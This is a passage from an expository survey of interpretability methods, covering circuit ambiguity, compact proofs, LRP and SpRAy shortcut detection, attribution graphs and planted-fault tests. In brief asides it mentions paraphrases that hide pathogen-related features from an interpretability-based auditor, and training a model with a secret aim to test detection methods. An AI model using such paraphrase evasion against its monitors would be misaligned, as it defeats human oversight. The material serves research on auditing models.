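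Rankings of inputs by importance also run into trouble when two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as annual income and monthly salary. Equally accurate models may rank the two in opposite orders, so a ranking that matches each model cannot stay the same across all of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a proof checked in the software Lean, that when inputs overlap in this way, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every input) at once. Averaging over many models is one way to avoid this, but the average describes the group of models rather than the one that refused our applicant.

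### Two circuits for one function

An account of a circuit can distinguish models that behave alike, as with TabPFN and TabICL. For example, two very small networks can compute the function XOR in different ways. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise.

- A counting network computes ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1). One neuron adds up the inputs, and the other cancels the result if both are on.
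- A difference network computes ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). One neuron detects a without b, and the other detects b without a.

| Input (a, b) | Counting network: neurons | Output | Difference network: neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

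The two networks agree on all four yes-or-no inputs, so no test restricted to those outputs can tell them apart. But their neurons behave differently, and anyone who knows the mechanism can predict that the networks will disagree at (½, ½). Kästner and Crook want this kind of knowledge for safety.

A mechanism is harder to identify in a network with more neurons than it needs, because several descriptions may fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They first looked for circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour on their own, then for ways to read each circuit as a set of logical operations. In one small network trained on XOR, they found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or about 45,500 combinations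 of circuit and reading in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for internal states that corresponded to its variables. A match required the states to respond to interventions as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 mappings between algorithms and the network. Some of the explanations proposed different algorithms, while others placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with the size of the network.

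Unlike the AND and OR example, where one explanation fitted two models, this case has thousands of explanations that fit one model. All of them correctly predict the model's behaviour on the inputs that Méloux and colleagues tested. An investigator who finds one of them can correctly describe what the network does on those inputs, but she may be wrong about how it does it.

Larger models show the same ambiguity, though researchers disagree about how much it matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. It finds that when the task stays the same but the statistics of the inputs vary, the search procedure returns circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices an analyst has to make and reports that its circuits are not interchangeable. An investigator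 loses little by picking one circuit if the alternatives are interchangeable, but otherwise her conclusion may depend on settings that another competent analyst would have chosen differently. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) adds that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

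Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict the model, control it or make good decisions about it. This works for many purposes. For example, an engineer who wants to correct the XOR network's output at one input can use any circuit that lets her predict which change will work.

The reply is weaker when someone wants to remove a capability. If 85 circuits can each perform the task, disabling one may leave others intact, depending on how much their components overlap, and the network might behave as before. An investigator would therefore need to know about the other circuits, or at least test the model again after the change.

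Others would keep the goal of a single explanation and tighten the criteria for choosing it. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures combine. They require the description of each part to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what that part computes, to within a set error ε. Calling a component "a mathematical function" would be true but not detailed enough. The descriptions must also combine to give the behaviour of the whole. Among the explanations that meet both requirements, they prefer the shortest.

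They justify this preference by treating an explanation as a message about the model. The total length of the message is

length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the model's behaviour.

A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections. Gauderis and colleagues therefore limit the error, then minimise the length of the explanation. This would eliminate many of the 45,500 combinations, since some readings are needlessly complicated. More than one might remain, because two explanations can be equally short. The length also depends on which concepts the reader already has, so Gauderis and colleagues substitute a measure of the model's own structure that a computer can calculate. Nothing guarantees that training produced the simplest mechanism that fits.

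*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what each kind of evidence establishes. It draws on neuroscience, where researchers have long had to infer mechanisms from recordings and interventions. A probe, like the one for a·b in TabPFN, shows that information is present but not that the network uses it. Intervening on a component shows that the output depends on it, but does not establish what the component does.

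When researchers temporarily silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird stops singing properly at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts other regions, so its effect does not isolate what the silenced region does. The opposite error can occur in neural networks. When researchers disable an attention head, later components sometimes compensate, which makes the head look less important than it was.

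Hu and colleagues recommend finding a case where rival accounts of a component make different predictions, such as the input (½, ½) in the XOR example, and testing it. Once several components have established roles, researchers can investigate how those roles depend on one another. They should then check which parts of the account still hold when conditions change and, if a different level of description (neurons, internal features or circuits) proves more stable, explain that level instead. For instance, sparse autoencoders can find different individual features from one training run to the next, while the wider spaces those features occupy stay much the same. An account of the wider space might then be reliable even if accounts of individual features are not.

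### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

Another way to judge a mechanistic account is to see whether it helps prove anything. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible sequences of four numbers.

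The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every sequence and count the errors. There are 64⁴ sequences here, or nearly 17 million, and each extra position would multiply that number by 64. Gross and colleagues wanted a method that needed less computation but still guaranteed a lower bound, a figure that the true accuracy cannot fall below.

They first worked out how the models find the largest number. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. These facts allow a much shorter proof. A model of this design is certain to be right on a sequence if it is right on a related set of simpler sequences, each containing at most three different numbers. The proof therefore has to check only the simpler sequences, and there are far fewer of them.

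Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simplifications. In the calculation that sets the attention weights, the pattern that tracks the size of each number is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. A proof can keep that pattern and assume the worst case for everything else. The table shows average results for the 151 models.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
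|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, ignoring that some components barely vary with one of their inputs | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Checking only the simpler sequences takes about four million times less computation than running the model on every sequence, and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation further lowers the guarantee much more. The last two proofs require about the same computation, but the one that uses more knowledge of the model guarantees twice the accuracy. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more mechanistic understanding. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter when the simplified account matched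 the model more closely.

This approach largely avoids the uniqueness problem. If an account of the mechanism is wrong, the proof gives a weak guarantee rather than a false one, because it allows for every difference between the account and the real model. An investigator can therefore use whichever account gives the best bound.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on which quantity it covers. With a bound of 95.3% on average accuracy, the model could still be wrong on almost 800,000 sequences, and the bound does not identify them. That may be acceptable for a test problem about numbers, but a safety investigator may care most about a few rare inputs. The method can handle other measures of performance if someone can define them precisely.

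Errors are the main obstacle to using this kind of proof on larger models. Each simplification leaves a remainder that looks like noise, and if nobody understands how the remainders interact, the proof has to allow for the worst possible combination. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices behind the attention weights, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

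### How far the proofs have scaled

Researchers have extended the proofs to harder problems, mostly in networks that are still small. Two teams had inferred different algorithms from the same kind of network, one trained to combine elements of a mathematical group, for example by working out the effect of rearranging five objects twice. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to settle the disagreement. They found structure that both teams had missed and proposed an account that combines the two teams' explanations.

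They then tried to turn each account into a proof. The earlier accounts gave no useful guarantee. The new one gave a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, which is good evidence for the account in those networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the same procedure for mechanistic explanations in general, because more accurate explanations give tighter bounds and simpler ones give shorter proofs.

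Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers with a non-linear layer, which the models in the four-number task lacked. These transformers add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described the layer's inputs and outputs in such models, but had established how it behaves only by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues showed that the layer approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. Mathematicians know how to bound the error of that approximation, so the team could bound the layer's output without trying every pair of numbers.

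People had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general procedure based on crosscoders, which describe the activations of many layers with one shared set of internal features. In experiments on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the procedure gives meaningful bounds for single non-linear layers, but not for the whole model.

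The mathematics shows why the step from one layer to many is difficult. If εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + new error in layer l,

where Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If each layer can double a difference, an error of 0.001 can exceed 1 after ten layers, even before the new errors are added in. The real error may be far smaller, but the proof cannot assume so.

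In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) set out to prove a narrower result about full-sized language models. Researchers often study a simplified stand-in for part of a model, such as a sparse autoencoder, and assume its internal features describe the model itself. Ladner and Althoff test whether this holds when someone rewords a sentence. In one example, a sentence's strongest features concern growing a pathogen, but a slight paraphrase replaces them with features about workplace culture. An auditor relying on those features would block the original request and allow the paraphrase.

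To measure the problem, they calculate a limit δ on how far the stand-in can differ from the layer it represents, anywhere in a region that contains all the synonym variants of a sentence. In GPT-2, δ was larger in later layers. Retraining the stand-in for one layer reduced δ by about 90%, but even then only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to survive rewording. Part of the problem comes from the model itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word. Their method certifies each layer separately because it cannot yet follow the full set of variants through the whole model.

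### Which safety claims these results affect

A Shapley score can support a claim about a single case, but only relative to a baseline. It also leaves "depended on" ambiguous. Our applicant at (1,1) scored 0.5 for income at both banks, yet she needed a high income to get the loan from the AND bank but not from the OR bank. A counterfactual query would distinguish the two cases.

A low score can mislead about whether a model relies on an input. With the same baseline and input, XOR gives each input a score of ½[1 − 0] + ½[0 − 1] = 0, yet changing either input reverses the output. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a score of zero that a model ignores an applicant's name. She can establish this for last year's applications by changing the name on each one to every alternative she wants to rule out, running the model again, and checking that the output stays the same. Bilodeau and colleagues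 recommend this kind of direct test, which requires no knowledge of the model's mechanism.

An investigator can still support a presence claim when many circuits are valid, because one component confirmed by interventions is enough. She cannot conclude that it is the only such component, or the one that matters most to the model's decisions.

That makes it harder to show that a mechanism is absent. A search that finds and removes one mechanism may leave another with the same effect, and none of the results above shows that a search has been exhaustive. A proof could sometimes make it unnecessary to show absence. If the bank could prove that changing the name on an application never moves its score by more than two points, it could rule out a larger effect of names without showing that no component infers race. However, the model might still infer race from an address.

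Compact proofs support bounds directly. The bank's two-point limit must hold for every application in a range, which is too many to check one by one, so proving it may be feasible only with some understanding of the model. So far, mechanistic accounts have produced useful guarantees about whole models only for small networks trained on exactly defined mathematical tasks.

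## Methods that pass between single inputs and whole models

Both traditional explainability (XAI) and mechanistic interpretability include work that passes between single inputs and whole models. Researchers in Berlin began with explanations of single pictures and used them to audit whole classifiers. Anthropic's researchers built a substitute for most of a language model, and they use it mainly to explain one prompt at a time. Surveys often sort interpretability research by what it studies. For example, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) write that traditional explainability looks for correlations between inputs and outputs, while mechanistic interpretability recovers the algorithm a model runs. If researchers kept to this division, XAI methods would explain only single outputs, and mechanistic methods would describe whole models.

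### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015, explains one output by dividing it among the parts of the input. It starts with the output score and works backwards through the network, one layer at a time. If neuron i contributes an amount zᵢⱼ to neuron j in the next layer, and neuron j already has relevance Rⱼ, then neuron i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) × Rⱼ

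where k runs over all the neurons that feed neuron j. The rule splits each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed.

Suppose a network takes two pixels as input and gives the picture a score of 10 for "horse". Two neurons contribute 6 and 4 to that score, and these contributions are their relevances. The first neuron received 3 from pixel A and 1 from pixel B, so three quarters of its relevance (4.5) goes to A and one quarter (1.5) to B. The second received 1 from A and 3 from B, so 1 of its relevance goes to A and 3 to B. Pixel A ends up with 5.5 and pixel B with 4.5, which add up to the original 10. On a real picture, the pixels' relevances form a heatmap of the areas that raised or lowered the output.

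LRP has features of both traditions as people usually describe them. It needs the weights and activations of every layer, whereas LIME and SHAP can work without access to the model's internals. But the heatmap it produces explains only one output for one input, and does not show what individual neurons did.

The propagation rule above is also one of several. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) object in *Every Component Is a Lookup* that different rules give different scores, and that the method provides no way to tell what a score means or which rule is better. Sarpong and Commey make much the same complaint about the assumptions behind Shapley scores.

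### From many heatmaps to one classifier

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to compare a neural network with an older kind of image classifier based on Fisher vectors, a statistical summary of an image. Both scored very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For some pictures of horses, however, the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, whereas the older model's highlighted the bottom left corner, where a tag identified the photograph's source.

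About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and it hardly appeared elsewhere in the collection. Nobody had noticed, because nobody looks through thousands of training pictures one by one. To test the suspicion, the team cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the older model's prediction and left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's output from "car" to "horse". Lapuschkin and colleagues call this a Clever Hans strategy, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

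So far this is a finding about a few pictures. To extend it to the whole collection, the team developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Use the eigenvalues of a matrix built from those links to judge how many groups are well separated, and show the groups to a person.

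For the older model, the horse pictures fell into four groups. The heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and wooden hurdles and similar riding scenery in another. They highlighted the source tag in the remaining two groups, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones.

SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so software fills in the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures those borders were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat them as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly changed the network's output. The single heatmaps contained evidence of the fault, but the researchers noticed it only when SpRAy compared heatmaps across pictures.

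This reliance claim about a stated population of pictures is well supported, because the researchers changed the tag and the borders and observed the outputs. The heatmaps show that the older model used the tag, but they don't show the mechanism by which it recognised one. Someone who only wants to know whether to trust the classifier may not need to know the mechanism.

SpRAy depends heavily on the pictures available. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that a model's heatmaps can look sensible on any picture that lacks the misleading cue. Clustering helps, but in their experiments SpRAy worked poorly when cues were complex or when very few pictures broke the misleading pattern. If no picture in the collection contains the cue, no heatmap will show it. SpRAy therefore cannot support a claim that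 a model lacks something, even a shortcut.

### From finding a shortcut to removing it

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger collections and used the results to repair models. One family of repairs, which Delzer and Bender tested, works on activations. Researchers compare the activations for pictures with and without a tag, all from the same class, and find the direction v in which they differ. If a is a picture's list of activations and m is the average for untagged pictures, they replace a with

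a − v vᵀ(a − m)

where v has length 1. This moves the picture along the tag direction until it matches the average untagged picture, and leaves everything else alone, so later layers can no longer tell whether there was a tag.

Tripathy and Buckmann did something similar in the mortgage study when they added a difference between two groups' activations back into a language model. So an XAI repair and a mechanistic experiment can be nearly the same operation. The repair's weakness is that its projection removes a misleading cue for every class, including any for which it is good evidence.

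Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation starts from counterfactual explanations instead. It generates slightly altered pictures that change the model's answer, and adds them to the training data so that the misleading cue no longer predicts the label. The method thus changes how a model treats everyone, using the kind of explanation that might have told one person how to get a different decision. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting models when data are scarce and the misleading pattern is strong. Methods based on XAI generally did better than the others, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent.

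### Describing every neuron

A heatmap shows which parts of a picture influenced a model's output, but not always which features of those parts mattered. If it highlights the mouth in a portrait, the model may have responded to the mouth's shape or its colour. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) addresses this by sending relevance back through only a few selected channels, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the picture. This gives several heatmaps for one picture, such as one for "mouth" and one for "watermark".

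Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), including Lapuschkin and others who developed SpRAy, went on to describe all of a model's neurons in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They compare a neural network with an aeroplane, whose engineers know what each part is for, and want to be able to check a network in the same way. That aim is close to the holistic understanding that Kästner and Crook call for, although it grew out of work on heatmaps.

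For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the pictures that activate it most strongly (30 were enough in the team's tests) and uses CRP to crop them to the relevant part. A second AI model, trained to match pictures with text, turns each cropped picture into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists describes the neuron. The second model also turns words into such lists, so a user can type "watermark" and find the neurons with the closest averages. CRP then shows which of those neurons matter to a given prediction or class.

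Dreyer and colleagues audited how ResNet50v2, an image classifier, recognises oxen. They listed proper evidence, such as curved horns, and misleading evidence, such as palm trees. Several of the neurons most relevant to "ox" matched Indian people, palm trees and carts, which often appear in the training pictures of oxen. The team repeated the audit on 26 other classes and found none for which the model used only proper evidence. For example, it relied partly on snow to recognise shovels.

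They also tested how these neurons affect the output, using generated pictures that contained the misleading evidence but no ox. With only a palm tree, a cart or a person, the model's ox scores barely overlapped with its scores for real oxen. On its own, the audit therefore seems somewhat alarmist, because a neuron can be relevant to a class without being able to produce that answer. But the concern was still justified, because with all three together, "ox" was among the model's top five answers for more than half of the pictures.

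SemanticLens is good at showing that a model has learned a concept but much weaker at showing that it has not. Its search covers every neuron, so a user does not need to find a suspicious picture first. It also lists the neurons that match none of the user's concepts, which a probe for one chosen concept would never reveal. Dreyer and colleagues found no neuron for Angus or Hereford cattle and concluded that the model had not learned these breeds. But a network can spread a concept over many neurons, none of which would match the search. The 30 pictures that activate a neuron most strongly may also reveal little about what it does when weakly active. Dreyer and colleagues write that SemanticLens could be applied to sparse autoencoders, which would help with concepts spread over many neurons.

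The accuracy of the descriptions also depends on the second model. The audit used Mobile-CLIP, which is related to the CLIP model that mistook an apple labelled "phone" for a phone, so it might misdescribe a neuron whose pictures contain writing.

### From a whole model to one prompt

Anthropic's attribution graphs go the other way, from extensive work on the whole model to an explanation of a single output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the researchers wanted to know whether its computation included "Texas" as an intermediate step.

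**Replacing part of the model.** A language model of this kind alternates attention layers with layers of neurons that process the information at each word. Since single neurons often mix unrelated concepts, the researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the neuron layers using internal features, only a few of which are active at once. Training minimises

error in imitating the neuron layers + a penalty for having many active internal features.

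The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million internal features, of which about 235 were active on an average word. Its imitation still had a normalised error of about 22%. Ameisen and colleagues also tested a smaller 18-layer model on a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. With a transcoder in place of its neurons, the model chose the same next word as the original on half of these prompts.

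The researchers then adjust the substitute so that it exactly reproduces the original model's output on one prompt. They run the original model on that prompt, measure the transcoder's error at each point, and add that error back in. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others, at their values from that run. The match is specific to that prompt because the errors and attention patterns come from it, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes of the same construction.

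**Measuring the connections.** With those parts frozen, each internal feature affects later ones in a simple linear way. The connection from a source s to a target t has strength

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is the change in the target's input for each unit of that activation. All the connections into a target add up to its total input, just as LRP's pixel scores add up to the output. For the Dallas prompt, the graph contains a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to promote "Austin". It also contains a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

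Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a pruning algorithm keeps those with the most influence on the output. The default settings remove about nine tenths of the internal features and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. People then group the remaining features by hand, so that several features for Texas, for example, become one box in a diagram.

The researchers check the graph by changing activations in the original model, because the graph describes the substitute, which may work differently. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group, left "say a capital" mostly unaffected, and led the model to name other state capitals. When they replaced "Texas" with the "California" group from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Some of the agreement between the graph and the changes inside the model follows automatically from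 how they intervene, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the final answer.

The Sacramento result is strong evidence for a presence claim, that on this prompt the model represents the state and uses it to find the capital. Lindsey and colleagues offer their findings as "existence proofs" and do not claim that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then revealed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The failures may matter more for safety than the successes. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in which the model refused a malware request disguised by scrambled spelling. The graph at the scrambled words was almost entirely unexplained error, and they could not trace the refusal's source.

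### Why there is no graph for every prompt

The transcoder's weights do not change with the prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues tried to read a general wiring diagram from them. They could calculate a fixed weight for the direct route between any two internal features, but many of the largest weights made no sense. Millions of internal features share the same channels, so two of them can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference.

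They reduced it by weighting each connection by how often its two ends are active together:

adjusted weight = fixed weight × E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

where E is an average over a large sample of text. The results were easier to interpret, but the correction brings the data back in. A connection that matters only on prompts missing from the sample drops to zero. So does one through which an internal feature reliably switches another off, because the two are never active at once. Haiku has an important circuit of this type, in which recognising a famous name suppresses a default tendency to say that it can't answer. For someone looking for a rarely used or suppressed mechanism, these are bad connections to lose.

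Attention is another obstacle, because the graphs take attention patterns as given and don't explain why the model attended where it did. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose "B" because of information at option B, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. A general diagram would have to explain how attention patterns form on any prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues say this needs new methods.

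The internal features may also be too narrow to carry over from one prompt to the next. The researchers found twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", but no internal feature was active on all of them.

The researchers did better with a small, well-defined task, adding two numbers below 100. This task has only 10,000 possible prompts, and when they restricted the diagram to internal features active on those prompts, most connections became interpretable. One feature, for example, responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and feeds others for answers ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" group on 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The general account thus worked where people could try every input, as with the small networks for which Gross and colleagues proved accuracy.

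Several papers extended the method in 2026. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applied it to a model that takes images and text, and human experts derived the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* applied it to image generators, where each graph explains one internal feature at one position and one step of the process, not a whole image. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* built the graphs the same way but traced back from a probe's score instead of the next word, which shows how a model comes to represent a concept whether or not the model mentions it. *CLT-Forge* provides an open software library for training cross-layer transcoders and drawing the graphs. This work makes the graphs easier to produce and more widely applicable, but each one still explains a single input.

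A more modest way to reach general conclusions is to test whether parts of one graph reappear in another. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* did this for questions about capitals by swapping the places named in the prompt. Whether an internal feature carried over seemed to depend on how early or late its layer was. Like SpRAy, this method looks for patterns across single cases.

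### Three techniques for three questions

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that such overlaps are not accidental. Researchers might attribute our applicant's score of 40 to her income and debts, to the past borrowers in the training data, or to neurons in the bank's network. Different communities study these three kinds of attribution, but Zhang and colleagues find the same techniques in each.

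| Technique | Inputs | Training data | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change something and measure the effect | Blank out part of the input; SHAP | Retrain without one example; Data Shapley | Activation patching; Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients to estimate the effect | Integrated Gradients | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fit a simple linear model to many such changes | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

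The similarity is often exact. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation without running the model again for each one. If v is the activation in one run, v′ is its value in another and f is the output, the estimate is

(v − v′) × ∂f/∂v.

If v is the applicant's income and v′ a baseline income, the same formula gives a simple feature attribution. Each connection in Anthropic's attribution graphs also has this form, because it is an activation multiplied by the weight wₛₜ, which is a gradient calculated with attention frozen. An attribution graph therefore consists of many small attributions, with internal features in place of pixels. In XAI, one variant of LRP for language models also treats attention patterns as fixed.

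Chen, Plaat and van Stein take this furthest. Their method, UNPACK, runs a language model once, holds fixed how the model selected information, and traces credit for the output backwards. The resulting graph shows which components feed which, the paths by which they produced the answer, and how much each input word contributed. In tests on models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the strength of a connection was a good predictor of the damage caused by cutting it (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers). The paths recovered known connections in GPT-2 Small's circuit for completing sentences with the right name, and the word scores passed a standard test of input attributions, so one calculation can evidently yield both a circuit and a heatmap of the input.

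A technique used on both single inputs and whole models can have the same faults in both uses. Suppose that the two inputs in the earlier example of the AND and OR banks are neurons that an investigator can switch on and off. Each neuron again gets a Shapley score of 0.5, whether the network needs both or just one. But disabling one neuron would remove the capability only if the network needs both. Chen and colleagues found another gap between credit and effect. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, and the researchers could tell that these components were not specific to the task only by comparing the results with those from prompts that lacked it.

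The unified view covers less of mechanistic interpretability than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues define attribution as a score for each part with respect to one output, so their component attribution is as local as SHAP. It measures how much a neuron contributed, but not what the neuron computes or whether it would do the same for another applicant. They also acknowledge that methods based on sparse autoencoders do not fit their three categories. In Anthropic's method, measuring connections fits the table, but training a transcoder to find understandable parts and checking what those parts mean do not. These last two steps are closer to what Kästner and Crook mean by working out a model's functional organisation.

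### What common techniques say about aims

Zhang and colleagues discuss the objection that the three fields developed separately, with their own motivations and standards, and may do best to stay separate. They reply that researchers can borrow each other's methods while keeping separate purposes. That is reasonable, but it means that sharing methods doesn't show whether the fields share a purpose. For example, researchers use the Shapley formula both to value a vendor's training data and to explain predictions, such as the one behind a loan refusal, and these are different aims.

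The overlap weakens one argument for separate aims, that safety needs tools XAI lacks. The Berlin researchers trace signals through every layer, describe individual neurons and edit activations, while Anthropic's researchers calculate gradients for one input at a time. An argument that the traditions differ has to rest on how researchers use the results.

By that measure, SpRAy and attribution graphs are closer to each other than either is to an explanation for a loan applicant. Both treat a single case as a sample of how a model works, and both are meant for people who study or build models. The applicant wants her own case explained and has little use for clusters of other people's refusals. Some of XAI's best-known work therefore serves people investigating models, and the aeroplane pictures show how comparing many cases can help them. Someone asking why the network recognised one particular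 aeroplane could have learned from its heatmap that the blue border counted. The researchers had such heatmaps for all 20 classes but overlooked the border until they compared hundreds of them.

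## Experiments with planted faults and known answers

Lapuschkin and colleagues suspected that a network used blue borders to recognise aeroplanes, and had to change the borders to check. Researchers usually need such tests because they don't know beforehand what a trained network has learned. They can avoid this problem by planting a fault themselves. For example, they can stamp a tag on the X-rays of one group of patients before training, or train a language model to pursue a secret aim, and then see whether an explanation method leads people to the fault.

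A model trained on data with a planted fault may still learn to make its predictions in some other way. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of tests for feature attributions, therefore pairs artificial data with hand-built models. Most researchers instead train a model on the altered data and test directly whether it learned the fault.

### Saliency maps for networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map should at least depend on the model it is supposed to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took trained image classifiers, including the large network Inception v3, and replaced the weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards. They then compared the new maps with the originals. In a second test, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95%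 of the labels but could only guess on new pictures.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps should look quite different from the trained network's. Plain gradients passed this test, as did GradCAM, which highlights regions of the picture using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its map of a bird hardly changed even when every weight was random. With Integrated Gradients, randomising the weights scrambled the signs of the scores but left the outline of the bird visible, so an analyst judging by eye might have accepted the map. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no model.

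The test's outcome depends partly on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. But a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong thing, so even a method that passes may give little support to a claim about a single case. A method that fails gives none.

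### Faults that nobody has mentioned

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal a fault that the investigator does not already suspect. The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and marked one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, one network had to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and the tag appeared on the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

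To check that a network relied on the signal, the team took pictures without it that the network had placed in some other class. They added the signal and calculated

spurious score = share of these pictures that the network now places in the marked class.

The researchers counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. The score directly tests whether a network relies on the tag, without an explanation method, but only someone who already suspects the tag could calculate it.

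The team then measured how similar various maps were. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for tagged hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tagged X-ray: its map against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
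| Normal network, tagged X-ray: its map against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
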